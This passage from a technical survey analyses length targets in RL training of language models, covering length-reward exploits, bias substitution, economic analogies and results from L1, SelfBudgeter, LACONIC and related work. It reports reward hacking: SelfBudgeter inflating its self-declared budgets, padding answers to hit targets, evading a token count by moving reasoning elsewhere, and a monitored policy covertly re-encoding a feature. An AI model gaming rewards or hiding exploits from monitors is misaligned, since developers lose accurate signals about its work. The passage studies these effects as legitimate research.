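|---|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0) | 1.5 | 0 | 100% |
| c = 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 50% |
| c = 9 | 0.15 | 0.675 | 10% |
| Exact | 0 | 0.75 | 0% |

The length exploit shrinks by a factor of 1 + c but never reaches zero. The reward's weight on length also matters again. Raising it from 2 to 4 would increase the mean length at c = 9 from 0.15 to 0.35. Such a policy appears to follow the target, since its answers get longer and shorter as the target moves, but its average answer is too long whenever the target is below 1.5.

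The shape of the penalty affects how much of the exploit remains. A large enough penalty per token, as in the question about the sky, removes any gain from overshooting. A quadratic penalty is close to zero for small misses, so a small enough overshoot still gains more reward than it loses, however large c is.

Quadratic charges do occur in practice. *BudgetThinker* (2025) trains reasoning models with GRPO to solve problems within a stated token budget B. The reward has one term for a correct answer, one for the right format, and a length term equal to

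$$\max\!\left(1-\gamma\left(\frac{B-|y|}{B}\right)^{2},\,0\right)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response and γ sets how quickly the term falls. Because the formula measures the miss as a fraction of the budget, 100 extra tokens cost a quarter as much when the budget is 2,000 as when it is 1,000. The term also stops at zero. Once a response misses the budget by more than a fraction 1/√γ, making it longer still costs nothing further. The reward for correctness has no length bonus of the kind that learned reward models have, but if more reasoning makes a correct answer more likely, the policy still has a reason to run over. That reason may be a good one. Soft binding doesn't distinguish extra tokens that solve the problem from extra tokens that only raise the score.

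### When an optimiser chooses the target

Often nobody knows in advance how long an answer should be, so a program or the model itself could pick the target length. If either picks it to maximise the proxy reward, the length exploit returns.

Any unconditioned policy can be split into two steps, choosing a length and then writing an answer of that length. Conditioning supplies the length, so the policy only performs the second step. Suppose a second policy is trained to choose the target length, with the same reward and β, and with the KL penalty applied to both steps together. Training the two policies is then the original optimization problem, so their combined optimum is the original hacked policy. In the example, the chosen targets would average 1.5.

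Without a KL penalty on the choice of target, the result is worse. A policy conditioned on length a earns an average proxy reward of

$$2a + (0.75 - 0.5a) = 0.75 + 1.5a$$

which rises with a indefinitely, so the optimiser picks the longest target it is allowed to pick. This doesn't take a sophisticated optimiser. A developer who tries five length settings and ships the one with the highest reward-model score is running the same optimisation by hand. So is a training program that sets its next targets to the lengths of the policy's highest-scoring answers. In the terms of Everitt and colleagues, there is now a path from the policy's output to the target, and from the target to the reward.

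Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) encountered a version of this problem in *SelfBudgeter*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to write down a token budget before solving a mathematics problem and keep to it. A user can also set the budget, but during reinforcement learning the model chose its own, and part of its reward depended on the solution's length relative to that budget. For a correct solution, this part was highest when the length was a fraction 1 − α of the budget and lowest when it missed the budget by more than a fraction α.

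The tolerance α let the model raise its reward by declaring a larger budget for the same solution. With α at 0.5, a correct 500-token solution earns 0.75 under a declared budget of 500 and 1.0 under a declared budget of 1,000. A separate penalty of 0.4 applied only when the budget exceeded the length of the original model's own correct answer, and it never applied to problems that model had failed. With a loose, fixed α, the model first learned to match its budgets and later began to inflate them, which the researchers call reward hacking. They responded by steadily tightening α from 6.0 to 0.1 during training. The finished model averaged 2,327 tokens on a standard set of competition problems, down from 5,327 before training, and its accuracy rose from 74.9% to 78.5%.

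In this case the model exploited the matching score rather than a reward model's bias toward long answers, and inflated budgets need not mean longer solutions. In one of the paper's comparisons, solutions to school mathematics problems averaged 1,258 tokens with rewards for format and correctness alone. Adding the matching score without the penalty on large budgets raised the average to 2,151, and adding the penalty as well lowered it to 1,232. But on much harder competition problems, adding the matching score without the penalty cut the average from 11,095 tokens to 4,672. A self-chosen target can therefore shorten answers, but it cannot support the argument that the policy has nothing to gain from the choice.

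### When the reward for length depends on something else

The third premise treats the length bonus as separate from the rest of the reward, which may not hold in real reward models. For example, a confident tone might earn more reward in a short answer, where it sounds decisive, than in a long one, where it is easier to check against the details. Lamparth and colleagues note that real reward models are non-linear in any set of features simple enough to analyse, so some interaction between features is normal.

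Suppose the reward in the example is 2L + C − 0.5LC. At length a, the first term is a constant 2a and cancels as before. The last term becomes −0.5aC, which still depends on confidence, so it stays. The effective weight on confidence is now 1 − 0.5a, and mean confidence becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[C \mid L=a] = -0.5a + 0.75\,(1-0.5a)$$

The policy's confidence exceeds the reference policy's at the same length by 1.125 when the target length is −1 (one standard deviation below average), and by 0.375 when the target is 1. A developer who asks for short answers to avoid padding would therefore get three times as much exploitation of confidence as one who asks for long answers.

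The restriction identity still holds, because its derivation never used the split into q and g. But fixing the length does not remove its whole effect on the reward. The target length still determines how strongly the reward favours other attributes, so whoever sets it is also choosing, probably without knowing it, how much the model will exploit them. Conditioning on confidence as well would fix this, but developers would first have to identify the interaction.

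### When the count misses what it stands for

The argument also depends on a usually unstated premise that the measured attribute is the one that matters. Developers who set a length target care about how much a reader has to get through and how much of it is worth reading, but the training program counts tokens. The identity holds for whatever f measures and may not hold for anything that f only roughly tracks.

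The reward model may overvalue apparent thoroughness, which long answers tend to have, rather than token count itself. Let T be apparent thoroughness, standardised like the other attributes and with a correlation of 0.8 with length under the reference policy, and let the reward be 2T. Unconditioned training with β at 1 raises mean thoroughness to 2 and mean length to 1.6, so the policy appears to be exploiting length. Fixing length at 0 leaves 36% of the variance in T, so conditioned training still raises mean thoroughness to 0.72. In general, if ρ is the correlation between the measured attribute and the one the reward overvalues, a fraction 1 − ρ² of the increase remains, which is about a tenth even when ρ is 0.95.

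In text, this might mean a 100-token answer filled with headings, a list of considerations and a remark that the topic is complex. It meets the target exactly but gives the reader less information than a plain paragraph would. This is evasion of the measure, in which the response satisfies the attribute as measured while the behaviour the target was supposed to control continues in another form. It can also happen when the count covers only part of the output, because the model can move text to the uncounted part. Similarly, a model told not to reason before it answers may reason inside the answer.

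## The argument that the pressure moves to other features

A reward model that overvalues length usually overvalues other things too, such as a confident tone, and these attributes tend to be correlated. Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting for one of them therefore redirects training pressure onto the rest, which they call bias substitution. Their argument is about remedies that edit the reward, such as length penalties. Whether it carries over to conditioning depends on how the attributes are correlated, what training holds constant, and what counts as relocating the pressure.

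### Three meanings of relocation

The simplest meaning is displacement, in which the policy exploits another attribute more than it did before the remedy. For example, its answers might be 100 tokens long but sound more confident than before. To show this, researchers have to compare a policy trained with the remedy to one trained without it.

A policy can evade the measure without anything increasing. In the earlier thoroughness example, a length target reduced the exploit without ending it. A before-and-after comparison would show only improvement, but it would be wrong to conclude from the token count that the exploit had gone. Lamparth and colleagues cite a related case in which a monitored policy kept using a known feature by covertly re-encoding it.

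The exploit can also return if an optimiser picks the length targets or if a prompt has no target. In the first case, answers can end up as long as they were before targets were used. In the second, if every training prompt included a target, training never corrected answers to prompts without one, and the policy may still pad them.

### Classifying what a remedy did

Lamparth and colleagues compare two optimal policies with the same β and the same reference policy. One, π, maximises the original proxy reward, and the other, π′, maximises the reward after a correction for one attribute. For every other attribute j, with measured value φⱼ, the off-target drift is the change in its average:

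$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j]$$

ΔJ is the same difference for the true reward. Drift counts only in attributes that the researchers call spurious, which means that they don't affect the expected true reward once the prompt and the other attributes are given. The signs of ΔJ and the presence or absence of drift then define the cases:

| True reward | No drift in other spurious attributes | Drift in at least one |
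|---|---|---|
| Rises (ΔJ > 0) | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same (ΔJ = 0) | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls (ΔJ < 0) | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A third attribute added to the earlier example shows where each case comes from. Let Q be real quality, let the true reward be wQ, and let the proxy be aL + bC + wQ, with all three weights positive. Under the reference policy, length has a correlation of ρ with confidence and σ with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. Deleting the length term from the proxy gives

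$$\Delta_C = -\frac{\rho a}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta J = -\frac{\sigma a w}{\beta}$$

If long answers tend to be worse (σ below zero), the correction raises the true reward. The outcome is a success when ρ is zero and a contaminated success otherwise. If long answers tend to be better, the correction lowers the true reward, and the outcome is overcorrection or harmful substitution, depending on ρ. If length is unrelated to quality, the outcome is neutral substitution or no effect.

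Overcorrection has two causes. The correction may be too strong, like the earlier penalty of 0.003 per token for a bonus of only 0.002, in which case a weaker one would do better. Or it may remove useful information, since longer answers often contain more, and then even a partial correction lowers the true reward. Lamparth and colleagues propose applying only a fraction of the correction to find out which has happened.

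### Whether the bar for substitution is too low

The classification counts drift whether the other attribute rises or falls. In one of the paper's worked cases, length and a second spurious attribute are correlated at +0.5, and the proxy rewards both. Removing the linear reward for length lowers the average of the second attribute by 0.156, and the paper's settings imply a fall from about 0.42 to 0.27. The case counts as neutral substitution because the true reward hasn't changed, even though the policy now exploits both attributes less. Since it exploits the second attribute a third less than before, it would be odd to say that pressure had moved there.

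In the formulas above, ΔJ depends on σ but not on ρ, so the drift in confidence doesn't cause the harm in a "harmful substitution". The true reward falls because shorter answers have lower quality, and it would fall by the same amount if confidence did not change. This follows from the definition of a spurious attribute, which has no effect of its own on the true reward. If overconfidence misleads readers, confidence isn't spurious in this sense, and ΔJ should include the harm it does.

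Measured drift is never exactly zero, so Lamparth and colleagues by default count a drift when it exceeds the sampling error. They acknowledge that checking many attributes this way produces false alarms, which they accept to miss fewer cases of substitution. Testing ten independent, unaffected attributes at a 5% threshold each gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. With a large enough sample, even a trivial shift will count as drift. For comparisons between reward models, they suggest thresholds based on effect size instead.

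The test is too lenient in other respects. It measures only averages, as the paper acknowledges, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident on half its answers and underconfident on the other half. It also covers only the attributes that someone thought to list.

Pressure should count as having moved to another attribute only if that attribute shifts in the direction the proxy rewards. The size of the shift also matters, because a detectable change may be too small for any reader to notice.

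The paper's formal definition of a mitigation requires the reward's linear dependence on the chosen attribute to shrink, so conditioning doesn't qualify. In the earlier example, a quadratic penalty for missing a target length of 0 leaves that dependence at 2, because the penalty is symmetric around the average length. Researchers can still calculate the same quantities to compare a conditioned policy with an unconditioned one, but the comparison won't detect every kind of relocation. If an optimiser chooses the targets under the original KL penalty, it restores the original policy exactly, which would count as no effect under the classification.

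### What moves at a fixed β

In the two-attribute example, where the proxy is 2L + C and the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5, conditioning on a length of 0 raises mean confidence from 0 to 0.75. A penalty that exactly cancels the length weight instead raises mean confidence to 1 and lowers mean length from 1.5 to −0.5.

The same rule gives both results. At a fixed β, confidence drifts by its correlation with length times the change in mean length:

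$$\Delta_C = \rho\,\Delta_L$$

Short answers hedge less under the reference policy, so a remedy that produces more short answers also produces more confident ones. Conditioning shortens the average answer by 1.5 and raises confidence by 0.75, while the penalty shortens it by 2 and raises confidence by 1. The penalty causes more drift in confidence only because it shortens the answers further. Conditioning on a length of −0.5 would also raise confidence to 1, while conditioning on 1.5 would leave it at 0.

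Both remedies count as neutral substitution because neither attribute affects the true reward in this example. They also pass the stricter test of direction because confidence has moved in the direction the proxy favours. But neither remedy changes the relative probabilities of answers of the same length. For conditioning, this is the restriction identity. For the penalty, it holds because the same amount is taken off every answer of a given length. At length 0, for example, mean confidence is 0.75 with the penalty, with the target and with neither.

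Whether this is displacement therefore depends on which answers are compared. The model's typical answers will be more confident than before, and may mislead readers more often. But testing whether training now pushes harder towards confidence requires comparing answers of equal length, and these would show no difference.

If length and confidence are independent under the reference policy, even the average stays put. The optimal policy then splits into two factors:

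$$\pi^{*}(L,C)\;\propto\;\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(L)\,e^{2L/\beta}\big]\,\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C)\,e^{C/\beta}\big]$$

A target or a penalty changes only the first factor. With β at 1, mean confidence is 1 both before and after either remedy. Zero correlation guarantees independence if the attributes are normally distributed. Real attributes can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, and the split into factors would then fail. It would also fail if length and confidence interacted in the reward.

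### A fixed price or a fixed budget

The coefficient β sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify moving one unit of KL divergence away from the reference policy. If β is fixed, removing the gains from length doesn't lower the reward needed to justify a shift toward more confident responses. The policy therefore stays closer to where it started.

In the example, the KL divergence at the optimum equals the variance of the reward under the reference policy, divided by 2β². Without conditioning, the reward variance is 3, so the KL divergence is 1.5. Among answers of length 0, only confidence varies and the reward variance is 0.75, so the conditioned policy's KL divergence is 0.375.

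If developers keep training, or lower β, until the conditioned policy has also used 1.5, the confidence shift doubles from 0.75 to 1.5. This happens at β = 0.5.

| Remedy | β | Mean length | Mean confidence | KL spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Length target of 0, same β | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Length penalty, same β | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Length target of 0, same KL | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
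| Length penalty, same KL | 0.58 | −0.87 | 1.73 | 1.5 |

With a fixed budget, the policy does become more confident at the same length, and this no longer requires length and confidence to be correlated. If they are independent, unconditioned training uses 2.5 of the budget and gives a mean confidence of 1. Conditioning on length at the same β uses 0.5 and leaves mean confidence at 1, but using the remaining 2.0 raises it to 2.24.

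With a fixed budget, the size of the remaining bias also doesn't matter. If the reward's weight on confidence were 0.1 instead of 1, mean confidence would be only 0.075 with a length target of 0 and β at 1. But if training continued until the policy had used a budget of 1.5, confidence would still reach 1.5, because no other feature would raise the reward. Few developers would keep training for such a small gain in reward, which is a reason to distrust the fixed-budget case as a forecast.

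Real rewards also partly reflect quality, which can take up some of the KL budget that conditioning frees. If quality is added to the example as a third attribute, with a weight of 1 and no correlation with the other two, unconditioned training reaches a KL divergence of 2.0, with confidence at 0 and quality at 1. Conditioning on length 0 at the same β raises confidence to 0.75 and leaves quality at 1. Lowering β until the KL divergence is 2.0 again raises confidence to 1.13 and quality to 1.51. In this case, part of the freed pressure has moved to quality, as the developers wanted, and part to confidence.

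These figures measure the conditioned policy's KL divergence from a reference policy that already writes answers of the requested length. If the reference policy ignored the target and wrote answers of that exact length only once in 100 tries, meeting the target would by itself require a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6, which is about three times the budget of 1.5. So a fixed budget intensifies the other exploits only if the conditioned policy can meet the target while using little of that budget.

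Lamparth and colleagues define their cases at a fixed β, but some common training methods come closer to fixing the KL budget. In the example, the KL divergence is proportional to the reward's variance, so dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, gives every policy the same KL divergence at a given β. Actual GRPO runs estimate the standard deviation from small groups and stop before reaching the optimum, so the match is only approximate.

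The paper also offers a version of its correction that rescales the reward to its original size, which is equivalent to lowering or raising β. The researchers recommend it for separating a reallocation of pressure from a change of scale. In this example, it reproduces the last row of the table. With independent attributes, it would raise confidence from 1 to 2.24, while the correction without rescaling would leave confidence unchanged. The rescaled version therefore shows the effect of the correction at a fixed budget.

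In the normal model, holding length fixed can only reduce the reward's variance, so conditioning never increases the policy's KL divergence at the same β, whereas a penalty can. Lamparth and colleagues give a case in which length partly offset two other attributes, and deleting the length term raised the reward's mean square from 1.25 to 2. At a fixed β, this would increase the KL divergence by 60%.

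### Tasks that compete for effort

Economists studied a similar problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who pays a worker for several tasks and can measure some of them better than others. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

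In the basic model, the worker chooses an amount of effort tᵢ for each task, earns αᵢ per unit of it, and bears a private cost C(t) that depends on all the efforts together. The worker increases each effort until its marginal cost equals its pay rate. Differentiating that condition shows how effort responds to pay:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\partial C}{\partial t_i}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\partial t}{\partial \alpha}=\big[C_{ij}\big]^{-1}$$

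Here Cᵢⱼ denotes the second derivatives of the cost. With two tasks, the effect of paying more for one on effort in the other depends on the sign of C₁₂. If it is positive, more effort on one task makes the other more costly, so a higher pay rate for test scores draws effort away from creative thinking. If it is negative, effort on one task makes the other less costly, and both efforts rise. If it is zero, paying more for one task does not change effort on the other.

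The normal example has exactly this structure. Choosing the policy's mean m amounts to maximising

$$w^{\top}m-\frac{\beta}{2}\,m^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}m$$

so the reward weights w act as pay rates and the KL penalty as the cost of effort. When length and confidence are negatively correlated, C₁₂ is positive, because the reference policy seldom writes answers that are both long and confident and moving towards them costs extra KL. The two attributes then compete, and a lower reward for length increases confidence. When the correlation is positive they are complements, and the same change reduces confidence, as in the worked case where the second attribute fell by 0.156. An economist would call only the first case substitution.

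Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can encourage a task in two ways, by paying more for it or by removing the rewards for whatever competes with it. Bias substitution works in the second way. If a reward model overvalues confidence, and confidence competes with length, removing the reward for length has the same effect as raising the reward for confidence.

The nearest counterpart to conditioning in their model is a ban. The worker has a main job that pays a commission α and several private pursuits, such as personal phone calls, which the employer can forbid but not ration. The worker spends time on each permitted pursuit until its marginal benefit drops to α, regardless of which other pursuits are permitted. So if the employer bans phone calls and leaves the commission unchanged, all the freed time goes to the main job. This assumes that the worker does at least some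 of the main job. Otherwise, part of the freed time would go to the pursuits that are still allowed.

With a fixed β, the penalty per unit of KL divergence stays the same when the policy can no longer raise its reward through length, so the policy stays closer to the reference model. If the total KL divergence is fixed instead, the divergence that would have come from changing length goes into other features the reward still favours.

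The analogy is weaker about harm. In the teaching example, the damage comes from neglecting work that nobody pays for, and cutting the pay for test scores helps to repair it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in one such case, where a building contractor's attention to detail is essential but impossible to measure, and a bonus for finishing on time would crowd it out. In reward hacking, the proxy over-rewards confidence as well as length, and cutting the reward for length then increases confidence, which was already over-rewarded.

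Workers and policies also differ in what makes shifting to other features difficult. A worker has limited attention, and using it takes effort. A policy has no such limit, and how hard it is for the policy to shift depends on a penalty that developers choose and on correlations between attributes in the reference policy's answers. Developers can measure those correlations in advance, but only for attributes they have thought to name.

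### Attributes the reward leaves out

Some attributes matter to people but don't appear in the reward at all. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, where a person wants more of each one. The attributes draw on a shared resource, and the proxy reward includes only some of them. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

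If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resource to increase a rewarded attribute. The new state would be feasible and would earn more proxy reward, so the original state couldn't have been the final one.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which the person's losses have no limit, whichever attributes the proxy includes. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns can satisfy the first condition. In the paper's example, a platform ranks content by ad revenue and engagement quality, leaving out diversity and community well-being. Overall value rises at first and then falls, and the same eventually happens for every other pair the platform could have chosen.

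Conditioning on length fits the assumption of a shared resource quite well. An unconditioned policy can add headings and confident summaries without cutting its explanation, because it can write more. In a response of exactly 100 tokens, every heading takes the place of something else. If the reward model rewards headings and doesn't penalize a missing step in the explanation, a tight length target creates a new incentive to drop that step. This is a prediction about real text, where attributes take up space. The two-attribute example can't show it, because its reference policy doesn't limit confidence at a given length.

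Two other assumptions fit less well, namely that optimisation runs to its limit and that no KL penalty holds the system near its starting point. With β above zero, an omitted attribute keeps its original distribution if it is independent of everything the reward favours, and moves up or down by a finite amount if it is correlated with a rewarded attribute. The theorem describes a trained policy better as β approaches zero and the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses.

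The theorem also concerns a fixed proxy that leaves out good things, while in bias substitution the proxy changes and the policy then exploits something it wrongly rewards more than before. A conditioned policy may have both problems, but evidence of one isn't evidence of the other. For example, finding that 100-token answers are vague doesn't show that they are also overconfident.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimiser must keep every attribute the proxy omits at its starting value, and the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in what the person wants. Conditioning on length does nearly the reverse, since it fixes one attribute that developers have named and lets all the unnamed ones vary. The KL penalty comes closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's constraint because it penalises any change from the reference policy, but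 that includes useful changes.

They also consider a person who keeps revising the proxy, much as developers do when they add a target for length, then confidence, then formatting. Each revision puts the attributes that currently matter most into the proxy. In their model, this guarantees improvement until the attributes the person cares about most all matter equally, provided that the optimiser wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. The guarantee also assumes that the person can tell which attributes matter most at each stage. Developers who add targets one at a time usually learn about the next exploit only after a model has been trained to use it.

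## Language models trained to obey a stated length

The most direct way to test conditioning is to reward a model for matching a length stated in its prompt. Researchers have trained several models this way, mostly to save computation or to follow users' instructions more closely. Their experiments show how accurately a policy can match a target length and how it does so. They provide much less evidence on whether other aspects of the answer change, because they were not designed to test that.

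### A token count in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. To each problem they added the instruction "Think for n tokens", with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They then trained the model with GRPO on the reward

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,\big|\,n-|y|\,\big|$$

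where the first term is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, |y| is the number of tokens the model wrote, and α is 0.0003. After 700 training steps they called the model L1-Exact. Another 120 steps with a different reward produced L1-Max, which treats n as a maximum:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n-|y|)+0.5,\;0,\;1\big)$$

The clip function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1.

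With a target of 1,000 tokens, the L1-Exact reward gives 0 to a wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens and 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 to a correct answer of 2,500 tokens. A correct answer scores below a wrong answer of the right length only if it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens. Training capped responses at about 4,000 tokens, so a correct answer could run that far over only when the target was below about 700.

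The model should not always keep going, because the extra tokens may not lead to a correct answer. Another 1,500 tokens incur a penalty of 0.45, so they increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of being correct by more than 45 percentage points. The length target is therefore a soft constraint, and each 100 tokens over it must raise accuracy by 3 points to offset the penalty.

L1-Exact rewards the model for padding a short answer, whereas L1-Max penalizes it. Under L1-Exact, a correct 400-token answer to the same problem earns 0.82, and the model can raise this to 1.0 by adding any 600 tokens that leave the answer correct. Aggarwal and Welleck acknowledge that this reward pushes the model to reach the target even when fewer tokens would do. Under L1-Max, with the same α, the 400-token answer earns 0.68 and a correct 1,000-token answer earns 0.5.

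L1-Exact came close to its targets on mathematics, but less so on other subjects:

| Test problems | Average miss | Root-mean-square miss | Root-mean-square miss after 500 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 33.5% |

The average miss compares the mean length of all answers with the target, so answers that are too long cancel out answers that are too short. They don't cancel in the root-mean-square figure, which implies a typical miss of about 380 tokens on mathematics for a target of 2,048 tokens, compared with an average miss of about 60. The extra training made the model match the target length more closely, but its answers were slightly less accurate at long targets. Aggarwal and Welleck think stricter adherence left the model less freedom to spend more tokens on hard problems.

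Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the target length. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, L1-Exact solved 12.3% of problems with a target of 1,024 tokens and 22.5% with a longer one. Over four mathematics benchmarks, it averaged 41.2% at about 760 tokens, the same as a non-reasoning model of its size. L1-Max reached 47.8% at about 820 tokens, compared with GPT-4o's 45.6% at 840. At long targets, L1-Exact was about one percentage point less accurate than the same starting model trained under a 4,000-token cap with no target.

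These results support the premise that training can make a response match its target, at least approximately and on familiar problems. They can't show whether a target removes the incentive to exploit length, because the automatic checker never rewarded padding. If the model benefited from using more tokens than the target allowed, it was because they helped to solve the problem.

Aggarwal and Welleck found that words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in outputs with a 4,096-token target as in those with a 512-token target. In one example, with 512 tokens, the model added 104,976 and 186,624, got 391,600 instead of 291,600, and gave a wrong final answer without checking. With 3,600 tokens, it checked the sum and got the problem right. The short version shows fewer signs of doubt, which is close to the rise in confidence we would expect for short targets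 from the earlier examples. But the word counts compare one target with another, not the trained model with the starting model. The starting model may also check less when it happens to write a short solution, in which case training with targets would not have changed how much the model checks at a given length.

The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger reasoning model trained with the same method, using both L1 rewards and budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

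### A limit on the average instead

*LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) controls length with a self-adjusting penalty rather than conditioning, since the prompt contains no target length. The method sets a token budget B for the average response and penalizes each response by λ · max((|y| − B)/B, 0). After each batch, λ rises if the average length was over the budget and falls if it was under.

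Liu and colleagues compared it with L1 on the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model. The accuracy and average-token columns cover four mathematics benchmarks, including MATH, which is fairly easy for these models, and AIME 2024, which is much harder.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens | Tokens on MATH | Tokens on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.1% | 5,176 | 3,019 | 8,140 |
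| GRPO, no length term | 48.4% | 3,484 | 1,767 | 6,122 |
| L1-Exact | 44.6% | 3,904 | 3,734 | 4,138 |
| L1-Max | 45.4% | 2,231 | 1,912 | 2,979 |
| LACONIC, B = 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 | 1,556 | 3,976 |

L1-Exact's solutions were nearly as long on MATH as on AIME. On MATH, they were longer than the starting model's and more than twice as long as plain GRPO's, yet L1-Exact solved 82.6% of the problems, against 85.9% for the starting model and 85.3% for plain GRPO. A reward for hitting an exact length would be expected to have this effect, because a target that suits a competition problem forces the model to pad its solution to an easy one. LACONIC could shorten solutions to easy problems and keep solutions to hard ones long, because only the average length mattered.

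The comparison is somewhat unfair to L1, which has to work at any length a user requests, while LACONIC learns one budget and must be retrained for another. LACONIC's budget also applies only to the training problems. A model trained with a budget of 1,000 tokens averaged 1,643 on the benchmarks.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, L1-Exact answered 36.7% of the questions correctly with 766 tokens on average. The GRPO model answered 43.3% correctly with 719 tokens, and LACONIC scored 43.4%. The difference in average length between L1-Exact and the GRPO model is too small to explain the gap in their scores. Perhaps having to produce a set number of tokens interferes with questions that call for little reasoning, but these two models were also trained differently, and Liu and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

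A longer target is not always better when correctness is the only reward. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained policies with length penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. One 4-billion-parameter model solved 24.7% of AIME 2024 problems at about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% at over 12,000 tokens when trained without a penalty. As length increased, the most common answer across many samples kept improving, but individual samples differed from it more often. They tested penalties rather than targets, but anyone who sets a target faces the same relationship between length and accuracy.

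### Word limits in chat

Chat models are a better test of the exploit because their training data does favor longer answers. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) took 3,200 pairs of answers that people had ranked and dropped those whose lengths differed by fewer than ten words. People preferred the longer answer in 1,894 of the remaining 2,977 pairs (64%).

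Yuan and colleagues' method, length-instruction fine-tuning, turns each preference pair into two new ones by adding a line such as "Answer the following instruction using 150 words or less" to the prompt. In one copy, both answers meet the limit, so the original preference stands. In the other, only the shorter answer meets the limit, so it becomes the preferred answer even if people had preferred the longer one. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model on both the old and new pairs. DPO adjusts the policy to favour the preferred answer in each pair without training a separate reward model.

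The test used 802 AlpacaEval prompts, each with an added word limit. The limit was the length of the shortest of three strong models' answers to that prompt, and that answer also served as the opponent. Any answer over the limit lost automatically.

| Starting model | Over the limit: DPO | Over the limit: with length instructions | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: with length instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
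| Llama 2 70B, base | 65.8% | 7.1% | 4.6% | 13.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 15.1% | 2.7% | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 58.1% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 7.1% | 3.1% | 25.1% | 25.6% |

GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, exceeded the stated length limit on 49% of prompts. Training the Llama 2 base model using a version of DPO with a length penalty reduced its violation rate only to 45%. When the researchers cut every limit to a tenth, the Llama 2 model trained on length instructions exceeded fewer than 10% of the limits, while the one trained with ordinary DPO exceeded nearly all of them.

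Most of the improvement in win rate seems to come from obeying the limit, not from writing better answers. Dividing each win rate by the share of answers within the limit gives a rough win rate for compliant answers. For the Llama 2 base model, this is 13.5% with ordinary DPO and 14.6% with length instructions. For the Llama 3 base model, it is 11.9% and 11.8%. These figures are rough because the ordinary models may have stayed within the limit mainly on certain kinds of prompt. Still, they show no sign that learning to obey the limit made the models' answers worse.

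Unlike an exact target, a maximum length does not cancel a length bonus. In the example about the sky, a limit of 300 tokens permits both the short answer, which scores 1.2, and the padded one, which scores 1.6, so a policy that exploits length would write up to the limit. The Llama 3 instruct model shows some sign of this. Under limits that averaged about 180 words, its answers averaged 143 words after ordinary DPO and 161 after training with length instructions, although the version trained with length instructions broke the limit less often. That version may have learned to pad up to the limit or to make better use of the space, and the almost unchanged win rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

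### Separating the length people want from quality

Reward models can also be given a length instruction, as Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*. They had found that ordinary reward models barely used the prompt. One model picked the preferred answer 62.8% of the time with the right prompt, 65.2% with an empty prompt and 60.9% with a prompt from another conversation. Such models also did no better than chance at telling which of two answers obeyed a length instruction.

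Training a reward model on pairs like those of Yuan and colleagues taught it to check length, but often at the cost of judging quality. Cai and colleagues therefore turned the comparison around. A standard Bradley–Terry model compares two answers to one prompt, while their response-conditioned version compares two prompts for one answer. Each original pair yields two new comparisons:

- They take the preferred answer, say of 200 words, and write a second prompt with a limit that it breaks, such as 120 words. The reward model should score the answer higher with the original prompt.
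- They take the rejected answer and write a second prompt with a limit that it meets. The reward model should score the answer higher with the limit than without it.

For the preferred answer y_w, the original prompt x and the prompt with the broken limit x′, the model is

$$P(x \succ x' \mid y_w) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x',y_w)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. Since the answer is the same on both sides, the reward model can't get the comparison right by preferring long answers. It has to check the answer's length against the instruction.

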